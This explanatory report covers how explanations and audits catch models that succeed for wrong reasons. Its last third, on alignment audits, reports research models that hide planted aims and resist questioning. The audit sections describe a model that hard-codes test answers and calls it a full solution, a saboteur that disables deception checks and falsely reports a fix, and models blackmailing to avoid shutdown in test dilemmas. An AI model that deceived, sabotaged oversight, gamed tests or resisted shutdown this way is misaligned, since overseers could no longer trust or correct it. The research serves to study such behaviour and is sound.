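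### What helps people find faults

Telling people what to look for has the best support. The evidence includes the message about bathrooms and a later experiment by Adebayo and colleagues with 200 participants. In that experiment, only participants who had both a warning about spurious signals and TCAV scores to check for them rejected the faulty dog classifier. A hospital could give its reviewers a list of possible spurious signals, such as tags, side markers, scanner type and signs of age, along with a way to test whether the model relies on each one.

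Comparing a bad model with a sound one probably also helps people turn down the bad one. The evidence is indirect, because the crowd workers who did well when they saw two newsgroup classifiers side by side could not turn down both.

Knowing the task partly protects people from following wrong AI advice. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) describes another experiment, on skin diagnoses with explanations, in which experienced doctors also resisted wrong advice better than lay people.

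Experts may gain less from explanations. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) cites a study in which less experienced clinicians benefited most from explanations and experienced ones did not benefit significantly. Knowledge of machine learning also seems to matter. In the survey by Kaur and colleagues, people who had used machine learning for longer gave the model lower ratings for deployment, and so did people who read the charts more accurately. The researchers had not planned this analysis, and a correlation can't show that experience caused the caution.

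People may also do better if they have to form their own view before they see the model's. When Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues asked people to estimate the price first, those who saw the formula corrected the model's price for the odd apartment just as well as those who didn't. This was a separate experiment with other changes, so the order of the questions may not fully explain the result. Other researchers have tested "cognitive forcing", which makes users stop and think before accepting a system's advice. *Assessing the Real-World Utility* reports that users often deferred even to wrong suggestions unless the system included such a step.

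Asking reviewers to find a model's faults rather than approve it follows the same idea but has less direct support. The 54 people who rated dog classifiers were already acting as quality testers, and some still recommended the faulty one. A general instruction to be critical may be too vague. One of the data scientists told Kaur and colleagues, "If I go in without a hypothesis, it's hard to evaluate" what the tool shows.

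Developers can test whether explanations help their reviewers. Davis and colleagues recommend giving the explanations to a random half of the participants and comparing how well the two halves do the task, rather than asking how much they trust the model. To test deployment decisions, developers would need to show reviewers several sound models and several with planted faults. Suppose heatmaps raise the share of faulty models that reviewers reject from 40% to 70%. If the share of sound models they reject rises just as much, the heatmaps have made them more suspicious but no better at telling faulty models from sound ones.

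## What can a check in a test environment miss?

A reviewer who reads every explanation correctly can still approve a bad model. The fault may never appear in the cases they see (a failure of coverage), or the model may rely on different features after deployment (a failure of transfer). Either way, the test score is good and the heatmaps highlight sensible places.

### How many cases are enough

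Suppose that a trigger, meaning a feature that sets off the faulty behaviour, occurs in a fraction p of inputs. The chance that n randomly chosen cases all lack it is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

If the trigger appears in one X-ray in 1,000 and a reviewer inspects 500, there is a 61% chance that none of them has it. The reviewer would need to inspect about 3,000 X-rays to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, or about 3/p for a trigger that appears in a fraction p of X-rays. A hospital that takes 100,000 X-rays a year would take about 100 that contain this trigger.

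By the same formula, a reviewer who finds no fault in 500 random explanations can be 95% confident only that the trigger occurs in fewer than about 0.6% of inputs, and only if they would have noticed it every time. A reviewer who recognizes the trigger half the time needs to inspect about 6,000 X-rays instead of 3,000. Reviewers may recognize a cue that nobody suspects less than half the time, since the data scientists tested by Kaur and colleagues missed most of the planted faults.

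All of this assumes that the inspected cases have the same mix of features as the inputs in deployment. If the trigger never occurs in the test collection, inspecting more of it doesn't help. Programs that sort thousands of heatmaps, such as SpRAy, have the same limitation, because they can't group explanations of images that aren't in the collection.

### Weakening what nobody has checked

A developer who downloads a model often has no access to its training data. *Preemptively Pruning Clever-Hans Strategies in Deep Neural Networks* (Linhardt, Müller and Montavon, 2023) considers a user who receives an image classifier that recognizes horses partly by a copyright tag. None of the user's own photographs has a tag. The classifier labels them correctly, the heatmaps highlight the horses, and the user reasonably concludes that it works for the right reasons. Later the classifier labels a cat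 as a horse because the photograph has a tag.

Their remedy is to weaken every part of the network that the inspected explanations did not vouch for. The user first confirms that the predictions and explanations look right on a set of clean cases. A program then multiplies the activity aᵢ of each neuron by a factor cᵢ, chosen to keep the explanations of those cases nearly the same while making the network as insensitive as possible overall. In simplified form, it minimizes

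E[(cᵢaᵢ − aᵢ)²] + λcᵢ²,

where E is the average over the inspected cases and λ sets the strength of the pruning. Setting the derivative to zero gives

cᵢ = E[aᵢ²] / (E[aᵢ²] + λ).

Suppose λ is 1. A neuron that responds to horses might have an average squared activity of 9 on the user's photographs, so it keeps 90% of its strength. A neuron that responds to tags might average only 0.01 on the same photographs, so it keeps about 1%, even if the user doesn't know that tags exist.

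However, one neuron may respond to both horses and tags, so a second version of the method scales combinations of neurons instead of single neurons. It keeps the combinations whose activity varies a lot across the inspected cases and weakens the rest.

In a test on film reviews, the researchers added the sentence "But that's just my unrefined opinion" to a quarter of the positive reviews in the training data. They then pruned the resulting classifier using 2,000 reviews that did not contain the sentence.

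| Test reviews | Original classifier | Pruned classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 92.4% | 90.1% |
| With the sentence added to all | 50.0% | 88.8% |

Someone who tested only on unchanged reviews would have preferred the original by 2.3 points. The classifier responded mainly to the letters "fine" inside "unrefined", which readers wouldn't guess from the researchers' description of the shortcut. When the researchers repeated the experiment without "unrefined", the classifier didn't learn the shortcut.

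Pruning helped less on harder tasks. In a collection of skin images, 1.5% of the pictures of ordinary moles contained a coloured patch. The improved version of pruning was the only method tested that raised accuracy on patched images by more than ten percentage points, but the classifier still partly depended on the patches. Retraining on clean images, which many developers would try first, raised accuracy on those images but barely changed it on patched ones. No method helped a classifier that associated grey frames with mountain bikes.

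The user also has to decide how much accuracy to give up without measuring the benefit, because they have no images with the trigger. Linhardt and colleagues suggest accepting a loss of 1% to 5% on clean data. Their method can't distinguish a shortcut from a legitimate feature that the model happens not to use in the inspected cases. In an X-ray model, it might weaken the neurons that detect a rare disease if none of the inspected patients had it.

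An experiment on finding blond people in photographs illustrates both effects. The original classifier treated shirt collars as evidence against blond hair. After pruning, it relied on collars much less and found more of the blond men and more of the blond people wearing neckties. But it found fewer of the blond people in hats or blurry pictures, whose hair was hard to see and for whom the weaker cues had been useful.

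### Models that tie on the test

Some shortcuts stop working because deployment changes what is in the picture. D'Amour and colleagues mention a skin-cancer model that relied on the ink doctors draw around lesions they already suspect. The ink reflects the doctor's judgement, which may draw on information that isn't in the picture, so the most accurate model on the collected images has to use it, and retraining on them would produce the same shortcut. But the model is meant to help a doctor reach that judgement, so there would be no ink when it is used.

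Other faults depend on the random seed used in training. Models trained with different seeds can score the same on the ordinary test and still differ on stress tests. The table shows the size of the differences that D'Amour and colleagues found.

| Models | Ordinary test | Stress test |
|---|---|---|
| 50 image classifiers | 75.9% accuracy on average, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points | 19.7% on heavily pixelated images, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points |
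| 100 language models that rate how similar two sentences are | Correlation with human ratings of 0.87 to 0.90 | Correlation with gender statistics of 0.3 to 0.7 |
| 100 language models that work out whom a pronoun refers to | 96.0% to 96.5% accuracy | Correlation with gender statistics of 0.26 to 0.51 |

The gender tests measured whether a model treated a profession such as "a doctor" as more like "a man" or "a woman", and how closely these associations followed the share of women in each profession. Some models relied on the stereotype much more than others that were just as good at the task. The image classifiers' ordinary scores barely predicted which classifier would do best on pixelated images.

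Researchers tested ten models for detecting eye disease in diabetics. The test images came from five types of camera, four of which appeared in the training data. Two of the models were almost equally well calibrated on the four familiar cameras, but their calibration clearly differed on the fifth. A model is well calibrated if, for example, about 70% of the patients to whom it gives a 70% risk are ill. A developer who inspected explanations only from the familiar cameras might not see the difference between the two models.

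A review of explanations applies only to the trained model that was reviewed, not to the training procedure. If a developer approves a model and then retrains it on the same data with a new random seed, the heatmaps from the first model are not good evidence of what the new one uses. Testing the COVID-19 models at new hospitals revealed this kind of problem, but only for the hospitals included in the tests.

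### Game agents that learned the wrong goal

In the video game *CoinRun*, a player runs past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes an agent (a program that learns by trial and error) trained on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. The agent became good at reaching the coin. When the researchers put the coin elsewhere, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level. It could still avoid the obstacles, so it had kept its skills but was using them for the wrong goal.

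A score alone can hide that an agent has learned the wrong goal. *CoinRun* (2023) repeated the experiment and found that the agent still got the coin in 59.13% of levels with the coin moved. A baseline agent got it in 55.50%, and the paper notes that the small advantage could come from avoiding monsters, lava and dead ends rather than from pursuing the coin.

Explanations would have had trouble revealing the wrong goal on the original levels. *Understanding RL Vision* explains a *CoinRun* agent's decisions by tracing its estimate of future success back to the objects on the screen that raise or lower it. This can show that the agent recognizes a coin and that seeing one raises its estimate. But on levels where the coin always marks the end, an agent whose goal is the coin and one that uses it as a landmark could produce the same explanation, though moving the coin would distinguish them.

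In *Pong*, a simple tennis game, an accurate explanation seems to have been misleading. *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) describes agents that easily beat the computer opponent. Their heatmaps highlighted the ball and both paddles, which suggested that the agents were aiming the ball past the opponent. But when the researchers hid the opponent, an agent could no longer return the ball. The opponent's paddle tends to move up and down with the ball, so an agent can use it to locate the ball.

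The heatmap correctly showed that the opponent mattered to the model, but it couldn't show why. The obvious reason was a sensible one, since any human player would watch the opponent too. A reviewer would have had to think of another reason for the model to look at the opponent's paddle, then hide the paddle to test which reason was correct.

Heatmaps revealed more about another *Pong* agent. In *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (2017), researchers first watched an agent play and thought that it lured the opponent to the bottom of the screen and then aimed for the top. The heatmaps showed that, as the ball approached, the agent depended on very little except its own paddle, not even the ball. The researchers concluded that it was exploiting the fact that the ball and the opponent always move the same way from the same starting position. This is a good reason to test the agent on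 a version of the game with some randomness before trusting it with anything else.

### Training on the test

Developers who find a fault can train the model on more cases like the ones it failed. This usually improves the model's test score, but the score may then no longer reflect how the model behaves elsewhere. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes an example from Anthropic, which develops the Claude language models.

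The researchers tested Claude in fictional dilemmas where it had a strong goal and an unethical way to achieve it, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Claude Sonnet 4 acted unethically in 22% of cases, averaged over tests of blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime. The researchers then trained copies of the model on different kinds of text, measured in tokens, which are words or parts of words.

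| Added training data | Amount | Unethical behaviour on the test |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the AI behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas in which it also discusses its values | About 30 million | 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face a dilemma themselves | 3 million | About 1% |

The two largest improvements in the last column are equal. But training on dilemmas like those in the test did not reduce bad behaviour on separate automated audits. The model trained to give advice did better on an automated assessment of this kind, although its training data was much less like the test and about 28 times smaller.

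Kutasov and colleagues call training on test-like cases risky because it makes misbehaviour harder to detect without reducing it much in general. Anthropic had used such cases in training Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5. Sonnet 4.5 almost never resorted to blackmail on the test, but in situations far from its training data it misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5. Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 differ in many other ways, so the controlled experiments are better evidence.

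The test became less informative even though nobody meant to cheat. Also, a model that can recognize a test may behave well only while being tested.

### What to do after a failed check

The most direct fix is to collect data in which the shortcut doesn't work, and sometimes a small change to the training data is enough. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the *CoinRun* experiment with coins scattered over the last 20% of each training level instead of always at the end. The resulting agent went for the coin wherever it was, including in parts of the level where it had never seen one.

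Hospitals often can't collect such data quickly, so developers may instead penalize the model for using the wrong features. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, add such a penalty to the quantity that training minimizes:

L = −Σₙ Σₖ y_nk log ŷ_nk + λ₁ Σₙ Σ_d (A_nd · ∂/∂x_nd Σₖ log ŷ_nk)² + λ₂ Σᵢ θᵢ².

The three parts of the formula have different jobs:

- **Right answers.** The label y_nk is 1 if case n belongs to class k and 0 otherwise, and ŷ_nk is the probability that the model gives to that class. This part is small when the model gives the correct classes high probabilities.
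- **Right reasons.** An expert sets A_nd to 1 if feature d should not matter in case n, and to 0 otherwise. This part is large if a slight change to a marked feature would change the model's probabilities.
- **Simplicity.** This part keeps the model's weights θᵢ small, which is a common precaution against memorizing the training data.

To test the penalty, the researchers put a small grey square in a corner of every MNIST picture. The shade of the square matched the digit in the training pictures but was random in the test pictures. A network trained without the penalty scored 55% on the test, while the same kind of network scored 96% on digits without squares. When the researchers marked the squares as irrelevant, the penalty brought accuracy back to about 96%.

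Developers also have to choose λ₁, the strength of the penalty. They would normally pick the value with the best accuracy on held-back data, but this doesn't work if those data contain the same shortcut. Ross and colleagues recommend increasing λ₁ until the right-answers and right-reasons parts of the loss are about the same size. If λ₁ is much higher than that, the model stops learning the task and does no better than guessing.

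The penalty requires someone to know which features are wrong. When nobody does, Ross and colleagues suggest training a series of models and penalizing each one for using the features that earlier ones relied on most. An expert can then compare several accurate models and choose the one with the best reasons. On the digits with grey squares, the second model in the series already reached normal accuracy, although no expert had marked the squares. But by the end of the series, some models were using the squares again, so later models aren't necessarily better.

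Pruning is a third possibility. A developer who has already identified the shortcut can target it without weakening everything that the inspected cases don't use.

### When the explanation becomes the target

A clean heatmap is weaker evidence that a model succeeds for the right reasons if the developer trained the model to produce clean heatmaps. That training penalizes the model's gradient with respect to certain features, but the model can still rely on a feature when that gradient is zero.

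Suppose t measures how visible the hospital's tag is, from 0 (absent) to 1 (fully visible), and the tag adds 3t² − 2t³ to an X-ray model's score for illness. The gradient is 6t − 6t², which is zero at both t = 0 and t = 1. If every training image has either a clear tag or none, the penalty for using the tag is zero and the gradient heatmap doesn't highlight the tag. But adding a clear tag raises the score by 1. Only changing the image, or using an explanation method that compares the image with and without the tag, would reveal this effect.

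Training won't necessarily find such a loophole, and in the experiment with grey squares it evidently didn't. The evidence is the accuracy on pictures with random shades, not the heatmaps.

Repairing a model by training on its heatmaps can make a clean heatmap much weaker evidence that the model is sound. As an invented example, suppose that half of all candidate models are sound, and that before any repair 90% of sound models and 30% of faulty ones have clean heatmaps. A clean heatmap then raises the chance that a model is sound from 50% to 75%. If 99% of sound models and 90% of faulty ones have clean heatmaps after the repair, a clean heatmap raises the chance to only 52%.

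Repairs inside the network can fail in a related way. Delzer and Bender describe a method that finds the direction in a network's internal activity that corresponds to a misleading cue, much as TCAV does, and removes it. They warn that the earlier layers must then stay fixed. If a developer keeps training them, the network may learn to represent the cue along a different direction, which would undo the repair. A test of the original direction might not detect this change.

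The same caution applies to explanations in words. The Claude models that improved most in the experiments by Kutasov and colleagues were trained on examples of careful ethical reasoning written for the user to read. A model trained on such text will probably write more of it, whether or not the reasoning determines what the model does. The model's behaviour on the separate assessment is better evidence that the training worked.

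A developer can also exploit this weakness deliberately. Biecek and Samek cite a survey of ways to manipulate explanations so that they hide biased reasoning. Some of these methods alter the training data. A hospital that buys a model should therefore ask whether the explanations it sees were used in training.

### How well repairs work

Delzer and Bender compared several repairs on the image tasks they had used to test SpRAy. The table gives the results for three of them:

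- *Balanced retraining* adjusts only the last layer of the network, using equal numbers of images with and without the cue in each class.
- The *concept penalty* works like that of Ross and colleagues but penalizes sensitivity to the direction that represents the cue, instead of to marked pixels.
- *Corrected counterfactuals* reuses the altered images from counterfactual explanations. The model trains on those where its own answer changed but the correct answer did not.

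The figures are average accuracies over four groups of images, formed by combining the two classes with the two versions of the cue.

| Task and misleading cue | No repair | Balanced retraining | Concept penalty | Corrected counterfactuals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness of a square | 51.1% | 52.1% | 79.6% | 94.5% |
| Smiling (watermark) | 51.3% | 57.5% | 68.7% | 79.6% |
| Blond hair (gender) | 72.7% | 73.1% | 74.5% | 79.1% |
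| Cancer (colour cast) | 55.3% | 63.2% | 81.3% | 78.7% |
| Cancer (colour cast, weaker correlation) | 75.4% | 81.8% | 75.1% | 75.4% |
| Maturity of follicles (size) | 72.5% | 82.7% | 79.8% | 83.9% |

The repairs based on explanations usually did best, but none was reliable on every task, and some serious failures don't show up in the averages. On the smiling task, even after the best repair, the model got only 51.2% right in the worst of the four groups, about the same as guessing. On the cancer task with the weaker correlation, corrected counterfactuals left average accuracy unchanged, while accuracy in the worst group fell from 42.1% to 36.2%.

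The comparison was also somewhat uneven. Corrected counterfactuals benefited from the second model, which was trained on balanced data and judged the altered images. Balanced retraining used only 32 images on most tasks, and the model under repair often classified all of them correctly already, so it could learn little from them. On the follicle task, balanced retraining used 372 images and came close to the best result.

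These results depend on the developer knowing which images contain the cue. When the researchers used labels from SpRAy instead, the concept penalty lowered average accuracy on the follicle task from 72.5% with no repair to 68.8%. A developer who didn't test the repaired model would have missed this drop.

Testing a repair is difficult when there are few images from the rarest groups. On most tasks, the researchers had 200 images for choosing settings and deciding when to stop training, and only two came from each of the rarest groups. Accuracy in such a group can only be 0%, 50% or 100%, so chance largely determines which version of a repair looks best. The researchers could measure how well the repairs worked because they had kept large test sets with many more images from these groups, which a hospital may not have.

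A faulty model is more likely to pass a check if the developer keeps trying repairs and checking again. Suppose a check wrongly passes a faulty model 20% of the time, and a developer tries five repairs that don't fix the fault. If the errors are independent, there is a 67% chance that at least one of the five models passes. The final check therefore needs cases that the developer didn't use to choose the repair.

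Some of those cases should pair the old cue with the wrong answer, to show whether the model still follows the cue. The developer should also search the repaired model for new shortcuts, preferably with an explanation method not used in the repair. For example, the newsgroup classifier switched from message headers to the names of frequent posters, which a test for headers alone would have missed.

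## How are language models examined for hidden aims before release?

A language model may give helpful answers because training taught it to help, or because training taught it to produce whatever earns a high score. The two kinds of model answer differently only when the scorer makes mistakes, so a good test result doesn't show which kind a model is. The wrong reason here is an aim, meaning an outcome that the model's behaviour serves across many different tasks, rather than a feature of the input like the hospital's tag on an X-ray. An alignment audit investigates whether a model has hidden or unintended aims or behaviours.

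Heatmaps, which highlight the parts of an input that influenced a model's output, help little in finding hidden aims. If a model adds chocolate to an omelette because recipes with chocolate score well, the user's request contains no words about scores for a heatmap to highlight. Auditors can ask a language model for its reasons, but the reasons it writes may not be the real ones, and training can teach it to withhold those. Auditors therefore also search the training data and the model's internal activity.

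### Breaking internal activity into features

For each token of text, every layer of a language model produces a long list of numbers. A single number in the list rarely corresponds to anything a person could name. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate network that redescribes the list as a mixture of a few ingredients, called features, which are often easier to recognize. Using one takes four steps:

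1. A program runs the language model on a large amount of text and records the numbers from one layer.
2. The autoencoder learns to turn each recorded list into a much longer list of feature activities, nearly all of them zero, and to rebuild the original list from those few active features. Nobody labels anything.
3. An auditor reads the passages in which a feature was most active and works out what they have in common.
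4. To check that the feature matters, the auditor strengthens or removes it while the language model is writing and sees whether the text changes.

In a common version, h is the recorded list, f the list of feature activities and ĥ the rebuilt list:

f = ReLU(Wh + b), ĥ = Df + c,

and training minimizes

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ.

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second term penalizes activity, so the autoencoder uses few features at a time. Each column of D is the pattern of numbers that one feature contributes, and all the columns have the same length.

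Suppose a layer had only two numbers and the autoencoder had three features, with the patterns (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The autoencoder could rebuild the activity (3, 4) from 3 units of the first feature and 4 of the second, with a penalty of 7λ, or from 5 units of the third, with a penalty of 5λ. Training favours the third feature. If that feature is most active in passages about scoring, the auditor has something to investigate. But training favours this description because its penalty is smaller, and the language model may not use the same one in its calculations.

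Unlike TCAV, an SAE doesn't need anyone to name a concept first, but it may produce many thousands of features. An auditor usually starts with the features that are active while the model behaves oddly.

### An auditing game with four teams

Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes a blind test of such methods. One group of researchers trained a model to have a hidden aim, and four other teams tried to find out what it was.

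The hidden aim was to get high scores from a reward model, which is trained to imitate people's judgements of answers. Developers often train chatbots to give answers that a reward model scores highly. The researchers invented 52 mistakes that reward models might make, such as favouring recipes that contain chocolate. They trained Claude 3.5 Haiku on documents that presented these mistakes as real, then trained it to exploit 47 of them.

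The resulting model also exploited the other five and new mistakes it first encountered during testing. The behaviours had nothing in common except that the model had learned to associate them with high scores, which is good evidence that it had acquired a general tendency to seek those scores and not just 47 separate habits. At first it readily admitted this when asked, so the researchers trained it never to reveal its reasons, partly by teaching it that reward models penalize such admissions.

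The four teams had different levels of access to the model, and only three could search a representative sample of its training data. After a period of open investigation, the researchers showed each team one of the odd behaviours and asked what caused it and what else the model did for the same reason. The three teams with data traced the behaviour to the reward models' mistakes and identified the full set, but the fourth team failed to do so.

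Auditors got some clues by questioning the model. It rated itself 8.5 out of 10 for sycophancy. When they started its answer for it, written as private notes about what not to mention, it sometimes added that it should avoid mentioning reward models. But all three successful teams made their main advance by finding the small group of training documents about reward models. They could then read the list of mistakes there or ask the model to recite what it had learned about them.

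The fastest success took one researcher 90 minutes with a sparse autoencoder. The team gave the model a sentence about an AI with potentially concerning behaviours and looked through the active features until they found one that was most active on the incriminating documents. Anthropic's researchers later gave the same sentence to an ordinary semantic search, which ranks documents by how close their meaning is to a query, and it found those documents just as well.

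The SAE was more useful when the auditor started from the odd behaviour. A semantic search of the training data for the omelette recipe with chocolate finds only other recipes, and it doesn't show which documents influenced a particular answer. The features active while the model wrote the recipe included some about reward models' mistakes, and switching these on and off showed that they caused the model to add chocolate.

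Anthropic says the work doesn't settle whether interpretability, the study of models' internal workings, is valuable for audits in practice. Four teams are too few to compare methods, and a real model's aim may not come from a small group of documents that spell it out. The teams also knew that something was wrong with the model, while people who inspect a model before release don't know whether anything is wrong.

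### The same aim in an open model

In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) repeated the training on Llama 3.3 70B, which anyone can download. They used the same documents but a simpler method for the later stages, in which the model learned to prefer answers that exploited more of the mistakes. They then trained it to resist questioning.

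After this, an automated questioner almost never got the model to reveal its aim, even when the questioner knew the secret. Two less direct methods also failed. Having the model write the user's side of a conversation, or complete a third-person description of the assistant, had revealed information about reward models in 1.2% and 11.4% of samples, respectively, from the original game's model. Both figures were close to zero in the replication.

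The researchers still found a clue in the model's internal activity, using an SAE that the company Goodfire had trained on the ordinary Llama model, without the planted documents. They examined the 20 features that were most active as the model began its replies. One of these features became active whenever the model exploited one of the mistakes, for example by giving a country's population in brackets, adding needless decimal places, recommending films or urging people to vote. It was also active on the documents that described these mistakes, which suggests that training had linked all these behaviours inside the model.

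An auditor might still have overlooked this feature. In the ordinary Llama model, it is mainly active on chemistry and other technical text, including some about machine learning, so its usual meaning does little to suggest a hidden aim. The researchers already knew what they had planted when they recognized the pattern. They didn't run an auditing game, and they say they are unsure whether the feature would have helped a team without that knowledge. Until someone switches the feature off and checks whether the behaviours stop, its activity is also only known to correlate with them.

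### Fifty-six models with planted behaviours

Both tests involved a single aim. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted 14 behaviours in copies of Llama 3.3 70B. Some, such as flattering the user, show up in most conversations, while others, such as a slight preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions, need a particular context. When a programming problem is impossible, one model writes code that only returns the answers needed to pass its tests and presents it as a full solution.

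Sheshadri and colleagues made four versions of each model, for a total of 56. They planted the behaviour using either example conversations or documents that described it. They then trained the model not to confess, either by having it imitate answers that hid the behaviour or by also penalizing answers that revealed it. Before this second stage, the models trained on documents confessed on about 51% of test prompts and those trained on conversations on about 9%. After training with both imitation and penalties, the rates fell to about 2% and 1%, respectively.

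An automated investigator based on Claude Haiku 4.5 examined each model 16 times with each set of tools. It could always chat with the model and usually had one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it submitted up to ten guesses, and another language model judged whether any of them described the planted behaviour.

Black-box tools use only a model's inputs and outputs, while white-box tools read or change its internal activity. The table shows how often the investigator succeeded with some of these tools. In the "scaffolded" versions, a helper model writes many varied prompts, runs them and gives the investigator the results.

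| Extra tool | Type | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None (chat only) | – | 35.5% |
| Writing the start of the model's answer, scaffolded | Black-box | 51.6% |
| Having the model write the user's messages, scaffolded | Black-box | 53.2% |
| Having the model continue raw text, scaffolded | Black-box | 58.0% |
| The same three tools without scaffolding | Black-box | 34.5–35.0% |
| Conversations from Petri, an automated auditing program | Black-box | 30.9% |
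| Steering internal activity towards honesty | White-box | 22.3% |

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) helped little with any of the four types of model. The best white-box tools were activation oracles, which are language models trained to describe another model's internal activity in words, and steering the model under investigation towards confession. How much the white-box tools helped depended on how the researchers had trained that model.

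| How the behaviour was planted | Training against confession | Average effect of white-box tools, compared with chat only |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Imitation | +6.7 points |
| Conversations | Imitation | Almost none |
| Documents | Penalties | −3.5 points |
| Conversations | Penalties | −3.8 points |

The scaffolded black-box tools also had limits. Having the model continue raw text worked in more than 80% of runs on models trained on documents, probably because these models had learned the behaviour from similar text. But on models trained on conversations and penalized for confessing, no tool of either type beat plain chat by more than 2.1 points. A developer who tested the tools only on the easier models would have badly overestimated how well they work.

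### Why the black-box tools did best

Much of the difficulty is finding an input that triggers the behaviour. One model gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers and behaved normally with everyone else, so someone who chatted with it under another identity would see nothing unusual. But when a tool made the model write the user's messages, it often invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. With the scaffolded version of this tool, the investigator discovered the favouritism in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another, while none of the white-box tools helped.

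Features can also help identify what triggers a behaviour. Another model was sceptical of AI regulation, but only in discussions of specific laws. On the version that was easiest to audit, the investigator identified this in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone. With an SAE, it saw active features about AI governance and regulation, asked the model about them and succeeded in 8 runs. It succeeded in 14 with activation oracles and 15 with the best black-box tools.

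Sheshadri and colleagues also found that some tools produced useful evidence when tested alone but did little to help the investigator. They call this a tool-to-agent gap.

The investigator often didn't use these tools. In two-thirds of the runs that offered the unscaffolded tool for continuing raw text, the investigator never tried it. When it could write the start of the model's answer, it often chose words the model would probably have used anyway. Scaffolding solved this by doing the work automatically.

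Some tools also misled the investigator. Models steered towards honesty often reported faults they didn't have, and the investigator spent its time on those. When the investigator had Petri's conversations, it questioned the model only about a third as often and adopted Petri's hypotheses, such as self-preservation, which it rarely raised otherwise.

Finally, an investigator can see relevant evidence and still miss the right hypothesis. On the model that cheated on programming tests, the SAE showed a feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. The investigator then asked general questions about puzzles and code, but never checked whether the model was writing answers to fit the tests. People reading heatmaps fail to recognize what they see in the same way, and a more capable investigator might well do better.

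All 56 models in the benchmark had something to find, and the investigator could make ten guesses, so the success rates don't show how often it would report a problem in a sound model. Narrow training of this kind may also leave clearer traces inside a model than an aim that develops gradually. If so, the benchmark was unrealistically easy for the white-box tools.

### Whether this counts against interpretability

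Sheshadri and colleagues suggest that white-box tools could complement questioning. They found the raw output of sparse autoencoders and activation oracles too long and noisy to use until they had filtered it in several stages, and they think more work on the tools could improve the results. Because nobody knows which kind of training produces models most like future ones, they recommend testing every tool on models trained in many different ways.

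Some researchers who commented on the benchmark thought this was too mild. The models had been trained to avoid confessing when questioned but not to hide their internal activity, so white-box tools should have had an advantage. Yet on the most resistant models, these tools did worse than chat alone. One commenter considered this a meaningful setback for using interpretability in audits. Another agreed about the current tools but pointed out that researchers have explored only a small part of what might be possible.

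The narrower conclusion fits the evidence better, because the benchmark tested particular tools used by one fairly small model. Even so, anyone who relies on white-box tools to conclude that a model has no hidden aims now needs evidence that they find things missed by questioning the model, which takes less effort.

A different use of SAEs did well in an easier test. *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) compares a model with a panel of reference models. The method subtracts the activity that a shared set of features explains and trains an SAE on the rest, which should contain what is unique to the audited model. The researchers planted three aims in Mistral and Qwen models: promoting a fictional dessert, defending Ptolemy's epicycles and advocating belief in the Flying Spaghetti Monster. The features they found were on average 5 to 22 times as active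 on answers that showed the aim as on ordinary ones. Suppressing these features while the model wrote its answer eliminated the planted behaviour.

This shows that the features cause the behaviour. But the researchers trained the SAEs on answers to prompts they already knew would bring out each aim. An auditor who doesn't know the aim has to find such prompts first, which was the hard part in *AuditBench*.

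### Three saboteurs and two sound models

Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, tested whether Anthropic's audit can find bad models without flagging good ones. They trained five versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Three learned to sabotage work at Anthropic but not to hide it from auditors, and two were benign. One saboteur, asked to repair a crashing program that checks AI outputs for signs of deception, made the checks return nothing and reported that the program was fixed.

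Petri, the automated auditing program, generated about 2,100 conversations from about 700 starting instructions. Bowman, who has a similar role in Anthropic's real audits, then had two hours to review the results. He classified all five models correctly. He put the chance that a model was trying to sabotage the company above 97% for each saboteur and below 50% for each benign model.

Petri's summaries and average scores exposed only one of the three. Petri had recorded clear sabotage by the other two and almost always scored the individual conversations correctly, but averaging hid the evidence. For example, if 20 of 2,100 conversations score 9 out of 10 for sabotage and the rest score 2, the average rises only from 2 to 2.07. Bowman found the evidence by reading the highest-scoring conversations.

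The benign models in the experiment were more erratic than the Claude models that Anthropic releases, which made the saboteurs harder to pick out. All three saboteurs would have stood out by their scores alone if they had been compared with a released model. But they also misbehaved in some programming tasks that had nothing to do with Anthropic, which gave the auditor more chances to catch them.

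The test is evidence that this audit would probably notice a current Claude model that openly sabotaged Anthropic, but not that it would notice one that concealed its aim. The saboteurs' reasoning sometimes included explicit statements that they intended to sabotage the company, and the Llama experiments show how thoroughly training can suppress such admissions. Treutlein and colleagues list two other untested cases: a model whose sabotage is subtle enough to pass for ordinary mistakes, and one that behaves well when it can tell it is being tested.

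### Internal evidence in a release judgement

By 2026, Anthropic was using white-box tools on models awaiting release. Its February report on Claude Opus 4.6 describes experiments with SAE features and activation oracles as practical tools for investigating behaviour. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, published in April, contains the clearest case of such evidence bearing on a judgement about a model. A system card is a developer's report on how it tested a model and what it found.

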